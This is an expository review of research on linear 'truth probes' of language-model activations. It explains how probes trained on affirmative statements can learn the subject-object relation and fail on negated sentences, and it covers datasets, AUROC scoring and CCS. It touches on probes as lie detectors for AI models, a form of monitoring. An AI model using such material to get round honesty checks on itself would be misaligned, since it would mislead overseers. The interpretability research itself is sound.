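# Truth, Negation and Subject-Object Relations in Probes of Language-Model Activations

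## Probes, statements and the three labels

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which anyone with the model's weights can record. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts some property of the text. Since 2022 several groups have built probes for truth by running a model on sentences that are plainly true or plainly false, recording the activations, and fitting a classifier to separate the two kinds. If this works, the probe can be used to check what a model represents as true without relying on the model's output. But many of these probes turned out to track a closely related property, whether the subject and object of the sentence belong together, and this mistake shows up only when the sentences contain the word "not".

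Four sentences are enough to show how.

| Statement | Truth (τ) | Polarity (p) | Relation (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Japan. | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in Japan. | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The truth label τ is +1 if the whole statement is true and −1 if it is false. Polarity p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The relation label r is +1 if the subject and object stand in the relation that the predicate names, and −1 if they do not, whether or not the statement is negated. For example, "Paris is not in France" is false, but its r is +1 because Paris is in France. The symbols τ and p come from *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024), which also includes the product τ·p as a separate term in its model of activations. For simple statements like these, r equals τ·p.

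In every row of the table, τ = r·p, because the word "not" flips the truth value and leaves the relation unchanged. Each label is either +1 or −1, so any two of them determine the third. Multiplying both sides by p gives r = τ·p, and multiplying both sides by r gives p = τ·r.

Without the two negated rows, polarity is always +1, so τ = r and the truth and relation labels are identical. Fitting a probe to either set of labels on the same activations therefore gives the same probe. Collecting more affirmative statements, covering more topics or using a bigger model doesn't change this. Using only negated statements doesn't help either, because then τ = −r and a truth probe is a relation probe with its sign reversed. In a mixed dataset, a classifier that tracks the relation perfectly is right about truth on every affirmative statement and wrong on every negated one. If nine in ten statements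 are affirmative, it scores 90%, which looks like a good truth probe with a little noise. If half are negated, it scores 50%.

Training a truth probe requires sentences whose truth value nobody disputes. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, limit "truth" to the factuality of declarative statements. They exclude answers to questions ("What country is Paris in? France"), insincere opinions, and false sentences that a model produces because a user asked for a wrong answer. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, add that the model must be able to know the fact and that the experimenter must be able to label the sentence without doubt, which rules out "France is hexagonal". The datasets therefore usually cover cities and countries, Spanish words and their translations, and chemical symbols.

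### Where the activations come from

A model first splits a text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. LLaMA3-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer computes an update for every token and adds it to that token's vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Each update can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to assign probabilities to the possible next tokens.

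This one-way flow is the main reason for reading the end of the statement. In Levinstein and Herrmann's example, "The earth is round", the vector over "The" cannot contain anything about roundness, while the vector over the last token can contain something about the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark tested whether it does by patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another. They gave LLaMA-2-13B, an older Meta model, two example statements with their verdicts, then "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and a cue for the verdict TRUE or FALSE. They ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and saved the residual stream at every token and layer. Then they pasted the saved vectors into the Chicago run, one at a time, and measured how far each moved the model's answer towards TRUE. Three groups of vectors mattered: those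 over the name of the city, those over the last word of the statement and its closing punctuation, and those that already decode into words like "true". Marks and Tegmark think the middle group holds a summary of the statement, including its truth, and they fit their probes there.

The full stop at the end of a statement matters because, without it, the last token is a word such as "France" or "Japan", and the difference between two activations mixes what the model has computed about the statements with the difference between the words themselves. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured this effect on pairs of true and false sentences that differ only in the final word. At layer 0, before the model has computed anything, the activations should not separate true from false. They did not when the full stop was included, but without it they did so slightly better than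 chance, averaged over six models. Marks and Tegmark saw something similar when they read the last word. The activations sometimes clustered by the word itself, with all the statements ending in "China" together whether they were true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann compared the two positions in some initial tests, found little difference, and used the token before the full stop. This may be because their statements were more varied than city-and-country pairs, but token position is still worth checking when two studies disagree.

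Bürger and colleagues chose layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, where the gap between true and false statements was largest relative to the spread within each group. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, applied the same criterion to several kinds of statement and found that this ratio peaks at different layers for different kinds.

### Finding a direction

A linear probe scores an activation by multiplying each number in it by a weight and adding up the results. Let a be the activation minus the average activation of the training set, and let w be the list of weights. The score is w·a, and the function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns it into a probability that the statement is true. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, which people call a "truth direction", and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. Earlier probes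 were often small neural networks, such as the four-layer probe by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell that Levinstein and Herrmann set out to reproduce. A linear probe is weaker, which is an advantage here because it cannot multiply one signal by another and so cannot compute r·p itself.

There are two common ways to choose w. Logistic regression finds the weights that give the known labels the highest probability, by minimising the sum of log(1 + e^(−τ w·a)) over the training statements. A statement adds almost nothing to the sum when its score is large and has the right sign, and a lot when the sign is wrong. Mass-mean probing, as Marks and Tegmark call it, needs no search. It sets w = μ⁺ − μ⁻, the mean activation of the true statements minus the mean activation of the false ones.

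Logistic regression and the difference of means can give quite different directions. Suppose the activations also encode some other feature, such as the length of the city's name, along a direction that is not at right angles to truth. Variation in length then shifts the truth score a little. Logistic regression is trained to classify correctly, so it tilts w away from the truth direction to cancel this interference. The difference of means does not tilt, provided that the feature varies independently of truth. The tilt helps classification, and mass-mean probing can reproduce it by multiplying the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary around their class means. The untilted direction seems the better guess at which direction the model itself uses. Marks and Tegmark found that the two methods were about equally accurate in their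 larger models, but that shifting activations along the mass-mean direction usually changed the model's answers more.

Neither method helps with the confound in the table. When all the statements are affirmative, the true statements are the ones whose relation holds, so both groups have the same average and the subtraction cannot distinguish truth from whether the relation holds.

### Scoring a probe

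Most of the numbers in this literature are AUROCs (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often shortened to AUC). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means that every true statement scores higher than every false one, and 0.5 is chance level. The measure doesn't require a cut-off between "true" and "false", which is convenient because, as Bürger and colleagues note, affirmative and negated statements need slightly different cut-offs.

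A value near 0 means that the probe ranks the statements almost perfectly but in the wrong order, whereas 0.5 means that it ranks them no better than chance. Vicidomini fitted a direction to affirmative facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. The direction scored 0.981 on held-out affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones, so a true negated statement outranked a false one only about 8% of the time. Reversing the direction would give a score of 0.921 on the negated facts, which shows that it still carried information about them, with the sign reversed.

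This makes the AUROC on negated statements a useful diagnostic. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that a probe might pick up instead of truth, including "true and contains no negation". A probe for that property would give every negated statement the same low score and get 0.5, while a probe for the relation would get 0. Some work does not separate these two outcomes. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) counts a probe fitted to affirmative statements as generalising to their negations if its AUROC there exceeds 0.5, so it treats 0.55 the same as 0.95 and does not distinguish chance performance from perfect inversion.

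### Relation and association

So far "belong together" has covered two ideas, association and relation. The association between a subject and an object is a matter of degree and does not depend on the predicate. The relation does depend on the predicate, and it either holds (r = +1) or does not (r = −1). Sydney and Australia are strongly associated because they occur together in an enormous amount of text, and a reader who knew only that might accept "Sydney is the capital of Australia". That sentence has r = −1, because the capital is Canberra, while "Sydney is in Australia" has r = +1.

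Marks and Tegmark suggest that mid-sized models may represent something like "close association", as between Beijing and China, which would correlate positively with truth on plain statements about cities and negatively on negated ones. The probability a model gives to a text follows the same pattern. For LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability was 0.85 on statements about which country a city is in, and −0.63 on their negations. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country.

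The four Paris statements separate truth from the relation, but they cannot separate the relation from association, because they contain a single predicate and Japan is both the wrong country and the less associated one. Separating the relation from association requires pairs like Sydney and Australia under more than one predicate. A study that uses only city-and-country sentences and reports a direction for the relation may well have found a direction for association instead.

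### What there is to find out

A model might not have a truth signal separate from its relation and negation signals at the point where the probe reads. It could record whether Paris goes with France and whether the sentence contains "not" without ever combining the two. A linear probe would then fail on the four statements in the table, because any score it could build from the two records has the form αr + βp + c. This score sums to 2c over the two true statements and also over the two false ones, so the probe cannot rank both true statements above both false ones. If a linear probe does separate truth across both polarities, the activations must already contain something that behaves like the product r·p.

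In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked several models whether statements were true or false and fitted probes at the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. In all six base models (models that have learned only to predict text), a probe fitted to negated city statements separated true from false perfectly. Laubrock concludes that the fact and the negation have been combined by that point. But on negated statements alone τ = −r, so a relation signal with its sign reversed would do equally well. Fitting the probe to affirmative statements and applying it to negated ones is a more telling test. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, two openly documented models, this probe tended to rank false statements above true ones, with results equivalent to AUROCs of about 0.18 and 0.16. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues,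 the same procedure gave about 0.69 and 0.98. A relation signal alone cannot produce these higher values, because it would have to point towards truth in both affirmative and negated statements.

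## How a probe for truth can learn the subject-object relation instead

Researchers usually train truth probes on affirmative statements, which are true exactly when their subject and object go together. Recording whether a subject and an object go together helps a language model predict text, so training probably produces a signal for this relation. A probe trained on affirmative statements may therefore be detecting that signal rather than truth.

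The step about the labels is arithmetic, while the claims about the training data and the model are empirical. The conclusion is only a possibility, because the model could also store truth, and the probe could be reading either signal or a mixture of the two.

### The 2023 classifier and its data

The best-known case is the classifier of Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They assembled 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They built all the statements except the scientific facts from tables, such as one with a row for each element listing its atomic number, symbol and other properties. A true statement joined an element to a value from its own row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1"), and a false one joined it to a value from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is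 34"). The truth label was therefore also the relation label, because it recorded whether the subject and the value came from the same row. For the scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and then for the opposite of each, and two people checked the results.

Bürger and colleagues describe this training set as wholly affirmative, while Levinstein and Herrmann say it contained few negations or other logical combinations. On either description, its statements are almost always true when the subject and object stand in the relation named, and false when they don't.

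Azaria and Mitchell fed statements to OPT-6.7b and LLaMA-2-7b, two Meta models with 32 layers each, and trained a separate small neural network on the activations from each of five layers. Each time, they trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so that the network could not succeed by learning about cities or companies in particular. At the best layer, accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA-2-7b. It varied widely by topic, and for LLaMA-2-7b it was 92% on cities but 69% on elements. When they showed OPT-6.7b a few labelled examples and asked it whether the statements were true, it was 54% accurate. To check for memorisation, they also trained the network on randomly shuffled labels. It then reached 62.5% accuracy on its own training data, against 86.4% with the real labels.

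Holding out a topic is a good test of whether a probe's signal depends on subject matter. It cannot show whether the probe learned truth or the subject-object relation, because the two labels also coincide in the held-out topic.

Azaria and Mitchell scored two negated sentences in a short list of extra examples. Their classifier gave "Humans don't need water" 0.03 and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress" 0.08, where 1 means true. Both sentences are false, so the classifier was right, and a relation probe should have scored both high. This is only weak evidence against the relation reading, because the list contained no true negated sentence. A classifier that gave every negated sentence a low score would have done equally well.

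### The test on negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann ran the missing test, on negated statements. They rebuilt the classifier on LLaMA-30b, a Meta model with 60 layers, and added another set of 10,000 affirmative statements about capitals. The classifier was 69% to 97% accurate on affirmative statements from topics left out of its training. They then negated statements from two of the topics, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives accuracies in per cent.

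| Test statements | Training statements | Layer 60 | Layer 56 | Layer 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, affirmative | Other affirmative topics | 82.6 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| Facts, negated | Other affirmative topics | 40.8 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Facts, negated | All affirmative topics and negated companies | 52.6 | 56.8 | 60.1 |
| Companies, affirmative | Other affirmative topics | 72.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| Companies, negated | Other affirmative topics | 55.5 | 46.0 | 43.1 |
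| Companies, negated | All affirmative topics and negated facts | 56.7 | 62.9 | 59.6 |

About half of the negated statements are true, so guessing would score 50%. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the classifier had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training data, rather than a representation of truth itself. They compare it to an image classifier that learns to tell cows from camels by the grass or sand in the background, and so mislabels a cow on a beach.

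They do not say which feature it was, but the classifier's scores narrow down the options. Most of the rival properties they list, such as "commonly believed", would still match truth on negated statements, since people who believe that Paris is in France also believe that it is not in Japan. To score below 50%, a probe needs a property whose match with truth reverses under negation, and the subject-object relation is the obvious candidate. But a probe that tracked only the relation and got 82% of the affirmative facts right should have got about 18% of their negations right, and the classifier got 37% to 41%. For companies the results are closer to chance. The classifier most likely tracked a mixture of truth and the relation, with the relation outweighing truth on the facts. However, a badly placed cut-off also pulls accuracy towards 50%, so these scores could hide a stronger inversion.

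Levinstein and Herrmann tried a second method, which needs no labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), by Collin Burns and colleagues, trains a probe on pairs made of a statement and its negation. If q⁺ and q⁻ are the probabilities that the probe assigns to the two, training minimises

(1 − q⁺ − q⁻)² + min(q⁺, q⁻)².

The first term of the CCS loss pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second pushes one of them towards 0. Truth satisfies both, because exactly one statement in each pair is true. A relation probe can't satisfy both, because "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" have the same r. It would give them the same score and incur a loss of at least 0.2 for every pair. But a probe can satisfy both terms perfectly by learning polarity, giving 1 to every affirmative statement and 0 to every negated one, and this is mostly what the probes learned. At the last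 layer they gave affirmative statements an average of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, and their accuracy on truth was 55%. Levinstein and Herrmann had standardised the activations of each group separately to hide the grammatical form, but this didn't help. Marks and Tegmark, however, found that CCS generalised about as well as methods with labels in the larger LLaMA-2 models.

### Whether the data or the model is at fault

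Adding negated statements to the training set raised the accuracy to between 53% and 63%, which Levinstein and Herrmann found surprisingly poor. This is partly because the training set had so few negated statements. When they tested on negated facts, it had about 16,000 affirmative statements and 550 negated ones. A classifier that followed the subject-object relation perfectly would be right on 97% of that set, so training had little error to correct by moving it towards truth.

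Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about which country a city is in, either alone or together with the negation of every statement. Adding the negations improved accuracy on other datasets, and most of the gain came from negated statements about Spanish vocabulary, a topic absent from the training data. This suggests that much of the 2023 failure came from the training set. Levinstein and Herrmann had expected more negations to give better probes, but their deeper worry is that some other property will always coincide with truth on the undisputed sentences that training requires.

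Azaria and Mitchell's classifier has weaknesses besides negation. When they tested it on 245 sentences written by OPT-6.7b, its accuracy at the best layer was 64%, or 71% after they raised the cut-off. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) tested the classifier on facts that language models had generated from a trivia dataset. It again generalised poorly, and tuning the cut-off brought no solid improvement.

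*Probing the Geometry of Truth* attributes failures on negated statements to the model instead, because the same simple probes carried over to negated statements on none of six topics in Llama-2-7B and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. As a control, probes were also trained on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. They got AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58 on statements about animals, and the same probes got 1.0 with the trained weights, so they were detecting something the model had learned in training. Because the animal statements were affirmative, however, the probes could have been detecting the subject-object relation rather than truth.

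The two explanations are compatible. If a model has not combined the relation with the negation at the layer in question, no training set will make a linear probe work. If it has, a probe fitted to affirmative statements can still fail, which Bürger and colleagues attribute to a second direction that the probe picks up along with truth.

### Two features that disagree on negated statements

Marks and Tegmark's conjecture about "close association" is a more precise version of the second possibility. Suppose that the model represents both truth and an association that matches truth on the city statements and is its opposite on their negations. True and false statements then separate in the same direction in both datasets if truth varies more strongly, and in opposite directions if the association does. If both vary strongly, the two directions are roughly at right angles, as Marks and Tegmark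 saw in LLaMA-2-13B.

A little algebra shows why. Let truth add the vector τu to an activation and let the relation add rv, where u and v can point anywhere. Among affirmative statements r = τ, so the mean of the true statements minus the mean of the false ones is 2(u + v). Among negated statements r = −τ, and the difference is 2(u − v). A mass-mean probe fitted to affirmative statements uses the direction u + v. The gap it finds between true and false negated statements is therefore proportional to

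(u + v)·(u − v) = |u|² − |v|².

If the truth signal is larger than the relation signal, the probe still works on negated statements, though less well. If the relation signal is larger, the probe inverts. If they are equally large, the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones, and the directions that separate true from false in affirmative and in negated statements are at right angles. When the relation signal is moderately larger, the result should fall between working and full inversion, as it did for the classifier on LLaMA-30b. In a training set with equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, half the true statements have r = +1 and half have r = −1. The relation then cancels out of the difference of means, which leaves 2u. This would explain why adding the negations helped.

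Features other than association can also correlate with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in another, even when no sentence contains "not". In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction separating true from false statements of the form "x is larger than y" was opposite to the one for "x is smaller than y", perhaps because the model represented which number was larger and a probe learned that instead of truth. Marks and Tegmark tested their conjecture only indirectly, by measuring how much probes improved when trained on statements and their opposites, and did not isolate an association feature.

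### Why training would produce a relation signal

To continue "The capital city of France is", a model has to retrieve "Paris". If the next word is "Rome" instead, the activations contain both the prediction and a conflicting word, and the conflict is evidence about the text. Azaria and Mitchell suggest that a model could use such evidence to predict what comes next. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a text is more likely to continue with the fact that people once believed this, whereas after the correct statement it is more likely to move on to other planets.

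Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, generalize this into a truth co-occurrence hypothesis and test it on a model small enough to analyze in detail. The hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. A model that detects one false statement can then better predict the next one.

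Their artificial training text consists of four-token sequences x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects and y and y′ are attributes. For example, x could stand for "the capital city of France", y for "Paris", x′ for "Churchill's nationality" and y′ for "British". Each subject has one correct attribute, written g(x). With probability ρ, both attributes in a sequence are correct. Otherwise the generator draws both at random from the whole list. Whether y is correct therefore says a good deal about whether y′ will be. When the list of attributes is long, a model that knows whether the sequence is a correct one saves

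H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits when it predicts y′. That is a full bit at ρ = 0.5 and about 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99.

The simplest version of the model has one attention layer, which averages over the tokens so far, and a normalisation step, which rescales every vector to the same length. Ravfogel and colleagues found that for a subject x, the attention layer adds the correct attribute g(x) and subtracts x. For an attribute y, it adds the subject that y belongs to and subtracts y. These terms largely cancel when y is the correct attribute for x, which leaves a shorter vector than when y is wrong. Normalisation stretches the shorter vector more, which amplifies whatever else it contains, including the retrieved answer for x′. So the model predicts the second attribute more confidently after a correct first pair. Normalisation also makes correct and incorrect sequences linearly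 separable, and Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without it, no linear probe on the y token could tell them apart.

They then trained all the weights of such a model from scratch, with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and ρ = 0.99. The model learned in two phases. Within the first 1,000 batches it memorised the facts, and it gave the correct second attribute a probability near 1 even in sequences where both attributes were random. A linear probe began to separate correct sequences from incorrect ones only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million sequences, and the change was abrupt. At about the same time, the model began to give g(x′) a lower probability in the incorrect sequences. This order makes sense because a model cannot compare y with g(x) before it has learned g. A higher ρ delayed the second phase, and at ρ = 1, where every sequence is correct, the second phase never occurred.

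Small transformers trained on English sentences in matching pairs (both true or both false) behaved the same way. Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for the effect in LLaMA3-8B, using sentences about which language a person speaks. Starting with two false sentences instead of two true ones cut the probability of the correct language by a factor of about 4.5. Adding the difference between the mean true and mean false activations at layer 11 tended to raise it again.

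None of the artificial sequences contains a negation. Ravfogel and colleagues call a sequence true when y is the attribute that usually goes with x, so their truth label is the relation label r. Because the data contain only one relation, it is equally a label for association. The sentences for the English-language models also came from one relation at a time, and the false ones were made by swapping in another object. The study therefore gives a detailed mechanism for a relation signal, which is the claim about the model that the argument at the start of this section depends on. It does not show how a model would get from that signal to the truth of a negated sentence, because the cancelling step compares the subject with the attribute and does not take a "not" into account.

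The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker than the evidence from the toy model. Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked about 2% of the events as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as chance would predict. But the annotators used this label for events that the article presents as not having happened. A truthful report that a ship did not sink contains a "false" event, so the result may partly reflect clustering of negated events.

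If the hypothesis is right, training pushes the model somewhat towards representing truth itself. Someone who writes "Paris is not in France" is unreliable, even though the relation holds between Paris and France, so a model that tracks reliability would do better with τ than with r. How much better depends on how often its training text contains negations.

### What models write after "not"

Before the truth probes, researchers had noticed that the output of language models often follows association and ignores negation. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, use "probe" in another sense, for a sentence with a blank that the model fills in. They tested BERT, a Google model from 2018, and several others on these sentences with and without a negation. BERT's first choice was "fly" after both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot", with a higher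 probability after "cannot". On most datasets, the rankings of the candidate words with and without the negation had a correlation above 0.85. A stray word could also change the answer, so that "Talk? Birds can" produced "talk".

Kassner and Schütze suspected that negated sentences are too rare in training text for models to learn negation, so they trained a BERT model from scratch on an invented corpus with as many negated sentences as affirmative ones. The model reproduced 90% of the sentences it had seen but still got only 20% of new ones right. After they trained it further with true/false labels, it got every new sentence right.

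Increasing model size did not fix the problem by itself. Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, gave models prompts such as "Ibuprofen isn't a type of" and measured how much weight they put on wrong completions such as "painkiller". The weight was low, under 15%, but it grew with model size. On tests of reasoning with negation, most models did no better than chance, and the only exceptions were models trained to follow instructions.

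The problem persists in 2026. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, built about 105,000 pairs of questions like "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". When a model answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was about 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. In the open-weight models, repetition became more common as confidence in the original answer rose, as we would expect if strong associations were driving the answers. However, people rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so some of the repeated answers may come from models treating the "not" as a slip. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also found that wording matters, with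 very different accuracy on the same content when a prefix carried the negation instead of the word "not".

A model can register a negation and still give the wrong answer. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", with two candidate answers. The models preferred the right answer in 92% to 97% of the affirmative prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Yet in at least 95% of the pairs, adding the negation moved the preference in the right direction, though not always far enough. Zhou and colleagues traced part of the shortfall to attention in the later layers, which promotes words associated with the subject, such as "frog". When they stopped the later layers from attending to most of the prompt, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama-3.1-8B.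 In the middle layers of that model and of Mistral-7B, they found activations that already represented the negated phrase as a whole, so that "not gas" promoted words like "solid".

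## The datasets that separate the three labels

To tell a truth probe from a relation probe, a dataset needs statements on which the two labels disagree, and only negated statements supply them. How many it needs follows from τ = r·p. Suppose that the relation holds in half of the affirmative statements and in half of the negated ones. Then r and τ both average 0, and because each is always +1 or −1, both have variance 1. Their correlation is the average of their product:

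corr(τ, r) = mean(τ·r) = mean(r·p·r) = mean(p),

since r·r = 1. The mean of p is the share of affirmative statements minus the share of negated ones. The correlation is therefore 1 for affirmative statements alone, 0.6 for a mix of 80% affirmative and 20% negated, and 0 for an even mix. In the mostly affirmative training set with which Levinstein and Herrmann tried to repair their classifier, the correlation was still about 0.93 if the relation held in about half of each group.

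The same assumption keeps truth uncorrelated with polarity in any mix of affirmative and negated statements, because mean(τ·p) = mean(r) = 0. If there are equal numbers of each, no two of the three labels are correlated. This is the 2×2 design, in which each fact appears in four forms, like the four Paris sentences.

The four forms also matter when an experimenter subtracts the activation of a false statement from that of a true one. Let truth add τu to an activation and the relation add rv, as before, and let polarity add pz. A true affirmative statement minus a false one gives 2u + 2v. "Paris is in France" minus "Paris is not in France" gives 2u + 2z, which mixes truth with polarity. Only an average over all four forms leaves 2u. Vicidomini makes false statements by changing a content word ("The Sun is a planet" for "The Sun is a star") instead of inserting "not", both to keep polarity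 out of the difference and because an extra word shifts every later token by one place. The relation remains in the difference, so Vicidomini studies the negated forms in a separate 2×2 set.

### A collection with one cell missing

Including "not" in a dataset doesn't separate truth from negation if the word always goes with the same truth value. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, built FLEED, a collection of fictional, logical, empirical, ethical and definitional statements. For every type except the ethical one, Google's Gemini-3-Pro wrote true claims and then turned each into a false one by adding "not" or "no", using an opposite, changing a quantity or substituting wrong information. This gave about 1,200 statements per type, half of them true. But every "not" added this way made a true claim false, so FLEED has almost no true negated statements.

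If a fraction f of the false claims use "not", the correlation between truth and relation is √((1 − f)/(1 + f)), and the correlation between truth and polarity is √(f/(2 − f)). With f at one third, these are 0.71 and 0.45. On the three remaining cells, τ = r + p − 1 exactly, so a linear probe could score perfectly by adding a relation signal to a polarity signal, although no such sum can rank all four Paris sentences correctly. Ying and colleagues were studying how truth varies between subjects, and nothing shows that their probes work this way, but high scores on these statements cannot rule it out. The ethical part may avoid this problem. Its statements describe an action and then give the verdict "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong", so all four cells exist if both verdicts follow both wrong and acceptable actions.

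### The main sets

The table lists the datasets that most truth-probe studies share. Marks and Tegmark assembled several of them, and Bürger and colleagues extended them to six topics. Others reuse them or build similar ones. Poulis and colleagues, for example, pair a set of facts with its negations and add counting and arithmetic tasks.

| Set | Template | Statements | Source | Separates | Leaves together |
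|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cities, neg_cities | "The city of X is (not) in Y." | 1,496 of each | Marks and Tegmark | truth and relation | relation and association |
| sp_en_trans, neg_sp_en_trans | "The Spanish word 'X' means (does not mean) 'Y'." | 354 of each | Marks and Tegmark | truth and relation | relation and association |
| larger_than, smaller_than | "X is larger (smaller) than Y." | 1,980 of each | Marks and Tegmark | truth and the order of the numbers | truth and relation |
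| element symbols, animal classes, inventors, facts, with negations | "X has the symbol Y."; "The X is a Y."; "X lived in Y."; varied | 186, 164, 406 and 561 affirmative | Azaria and Mitchell; negations by Bürger and colleagues and, for facts, Levinstein and Herrmann | truth and relation | relation and association |
| German versions of the six topics | Translations | 50 affirmative and 50 negated per topic | Bürger and colleagues | truth and relation; truth and English wording | relation and association |
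| conjunctions | "It is the case both that … and that …" | 1,500 about cities; 500 per topic | Marks and Tegmark; Bürger and colleagues | truth of the whole and truth of one part | truth and the number of relations that hold |
| disjunctions | "It is the case either that … or that …" | 1,500 about cities; 500 per topic | Marks and Tegmark; Bürger and colleagues | truth of the whole and truth of one part | truth and the number of relations that hold |
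| CounterFact statements | Varied, one fact each | About 31,960 | Adapted by Marks and Tegmark | none of the three labels | truth, relation and association |
| common claims | Varied sentences written by GPT-3 | 4,450 | Adapted by Marks and Tegmark | little: some negations, no polarity label | truth and relation, mostly |
| FLEED, without the ethical part | Varied | 4,800 | Ying and colleagues | truth and relation, in part | truth and the sum r + p |

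Marks and Tegmark took cities from a public list of places, keeping those with more than 500,000 people, a unique name and a widely recognised country. They dropped city-states, where the city and country are the same. They wrote one true and one false statement for each remaining city. For the Spanish words, they gave half the list the right translation and half a wrong one from the same list. Marks, who speaks Spanish, then deleted ambiguous words by hand. The negated sets also separate truth from the probability of the text, because negation reverses the correlation between them. In the Spanish set, the correlation between truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a statement is 0.95, and in the negated version it is −0.89.

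Conjunctions and disjunctions of affirmative statements test whether a probe works on longer sentences, but neither set on its own separates truth from the relation. A conjunction is true when both relations hold, so a probe that adds the two relation signals ranks every true conjunction above every false one, and it does equally well on disjunctions. Pooling the two sets would help, because one true part and one false part make a false conjunction but a true disjunction.

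Marks and Tegmark balanced their conjunctions by making each part true with probability 1/√2, independently of the other, so that half of the conjunctions are true. For disjunctions they used 1 − 1/√2. Even so, a probe that used only the last part of a conjunction would be right 79% of the time, because it would be correct whenever both parts are true (50%) and whenever the last part is false (29%).

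The German statements add variety in how negation is expressed. German often negates a noun with "kein" instead of "nicht", and one of the translated sentences uses "kein" to say that fire needs no oxygen. Bürger and colleagues translated the statements with DeepL, and Bürger, a native speaker, checked the translations.

Kevin Meng and colleagues built CounterFact in 2022 for editing a model's factual knowledge, and Laubrock tested models on it and on negated city statements in 2026. Its statements take forms such as "Michel Denisot spoke the language French" (true) and the same sentence with "Russian" (false). These statements are affirmative, so the truth and relation labels coincide. The set also contains many obscure facts. Vicidomini gave fourteen small models 200 CounterFact prompts each, and a model's most likely continuation contained the right answer for 26% to 42% of them, depending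 on the model. These rates are lower bounds on the share of facts the models had learned, since a model may have learned a fact and still continue the prompt differently. But a probe that fails on this set may be failing on facts that the model never learned.

People sorted the common claims into true, false and neither, and Marks and Tegmark later dropped the last group. The claims include natural negations such as "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", which is labeled "true" even though tomatoes count as a vegetable in cooking.

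Even the tidier topics have doubtful labels. The inventors dataset assigns each inventor one country, although some lived in more than one. It labels "Gideon Sundback did not live in the U.S." as true, and Bürger and colleagues list the sentence among their classifier's errors. The classifier was right, because Sundback, who developed the modern zip fastener, emigrated from Sweden and spent most of his career in Pennsylvania.

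### Training on statements and their opposites

Marks and Tegmark tested how much negated statements in the training data help probes generalize. They trained probes on three LLaMA-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and tested each probe on all their other datasets, including the company, common-claim and CounterFact sets. Adding neg_cities to cities helped mostly on neg_sp_en_trans, so training on "is not in" statements about cities helped with "does not mean" statements about words.

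More surprisingly, adding smaller_than to larger_than also raised the average. Neither set resembles the sets that the probes then had to classify, and neither contains "not", so exposure to negation cannot explain the gain. Marks and Tegmark attribute it to training on both sets, which cancels features that indicate truth in only one of them, such as which number is larger. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on the two number sets together scored above 95% on the Spanish words with every fitting method.

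Bürger and colleagues found that adding negated statements to the training data also improved the separation of true from false conjunctions and disjunctions in LLaMA3-8B. Adding conjunctions and disjunctions as well changed little.

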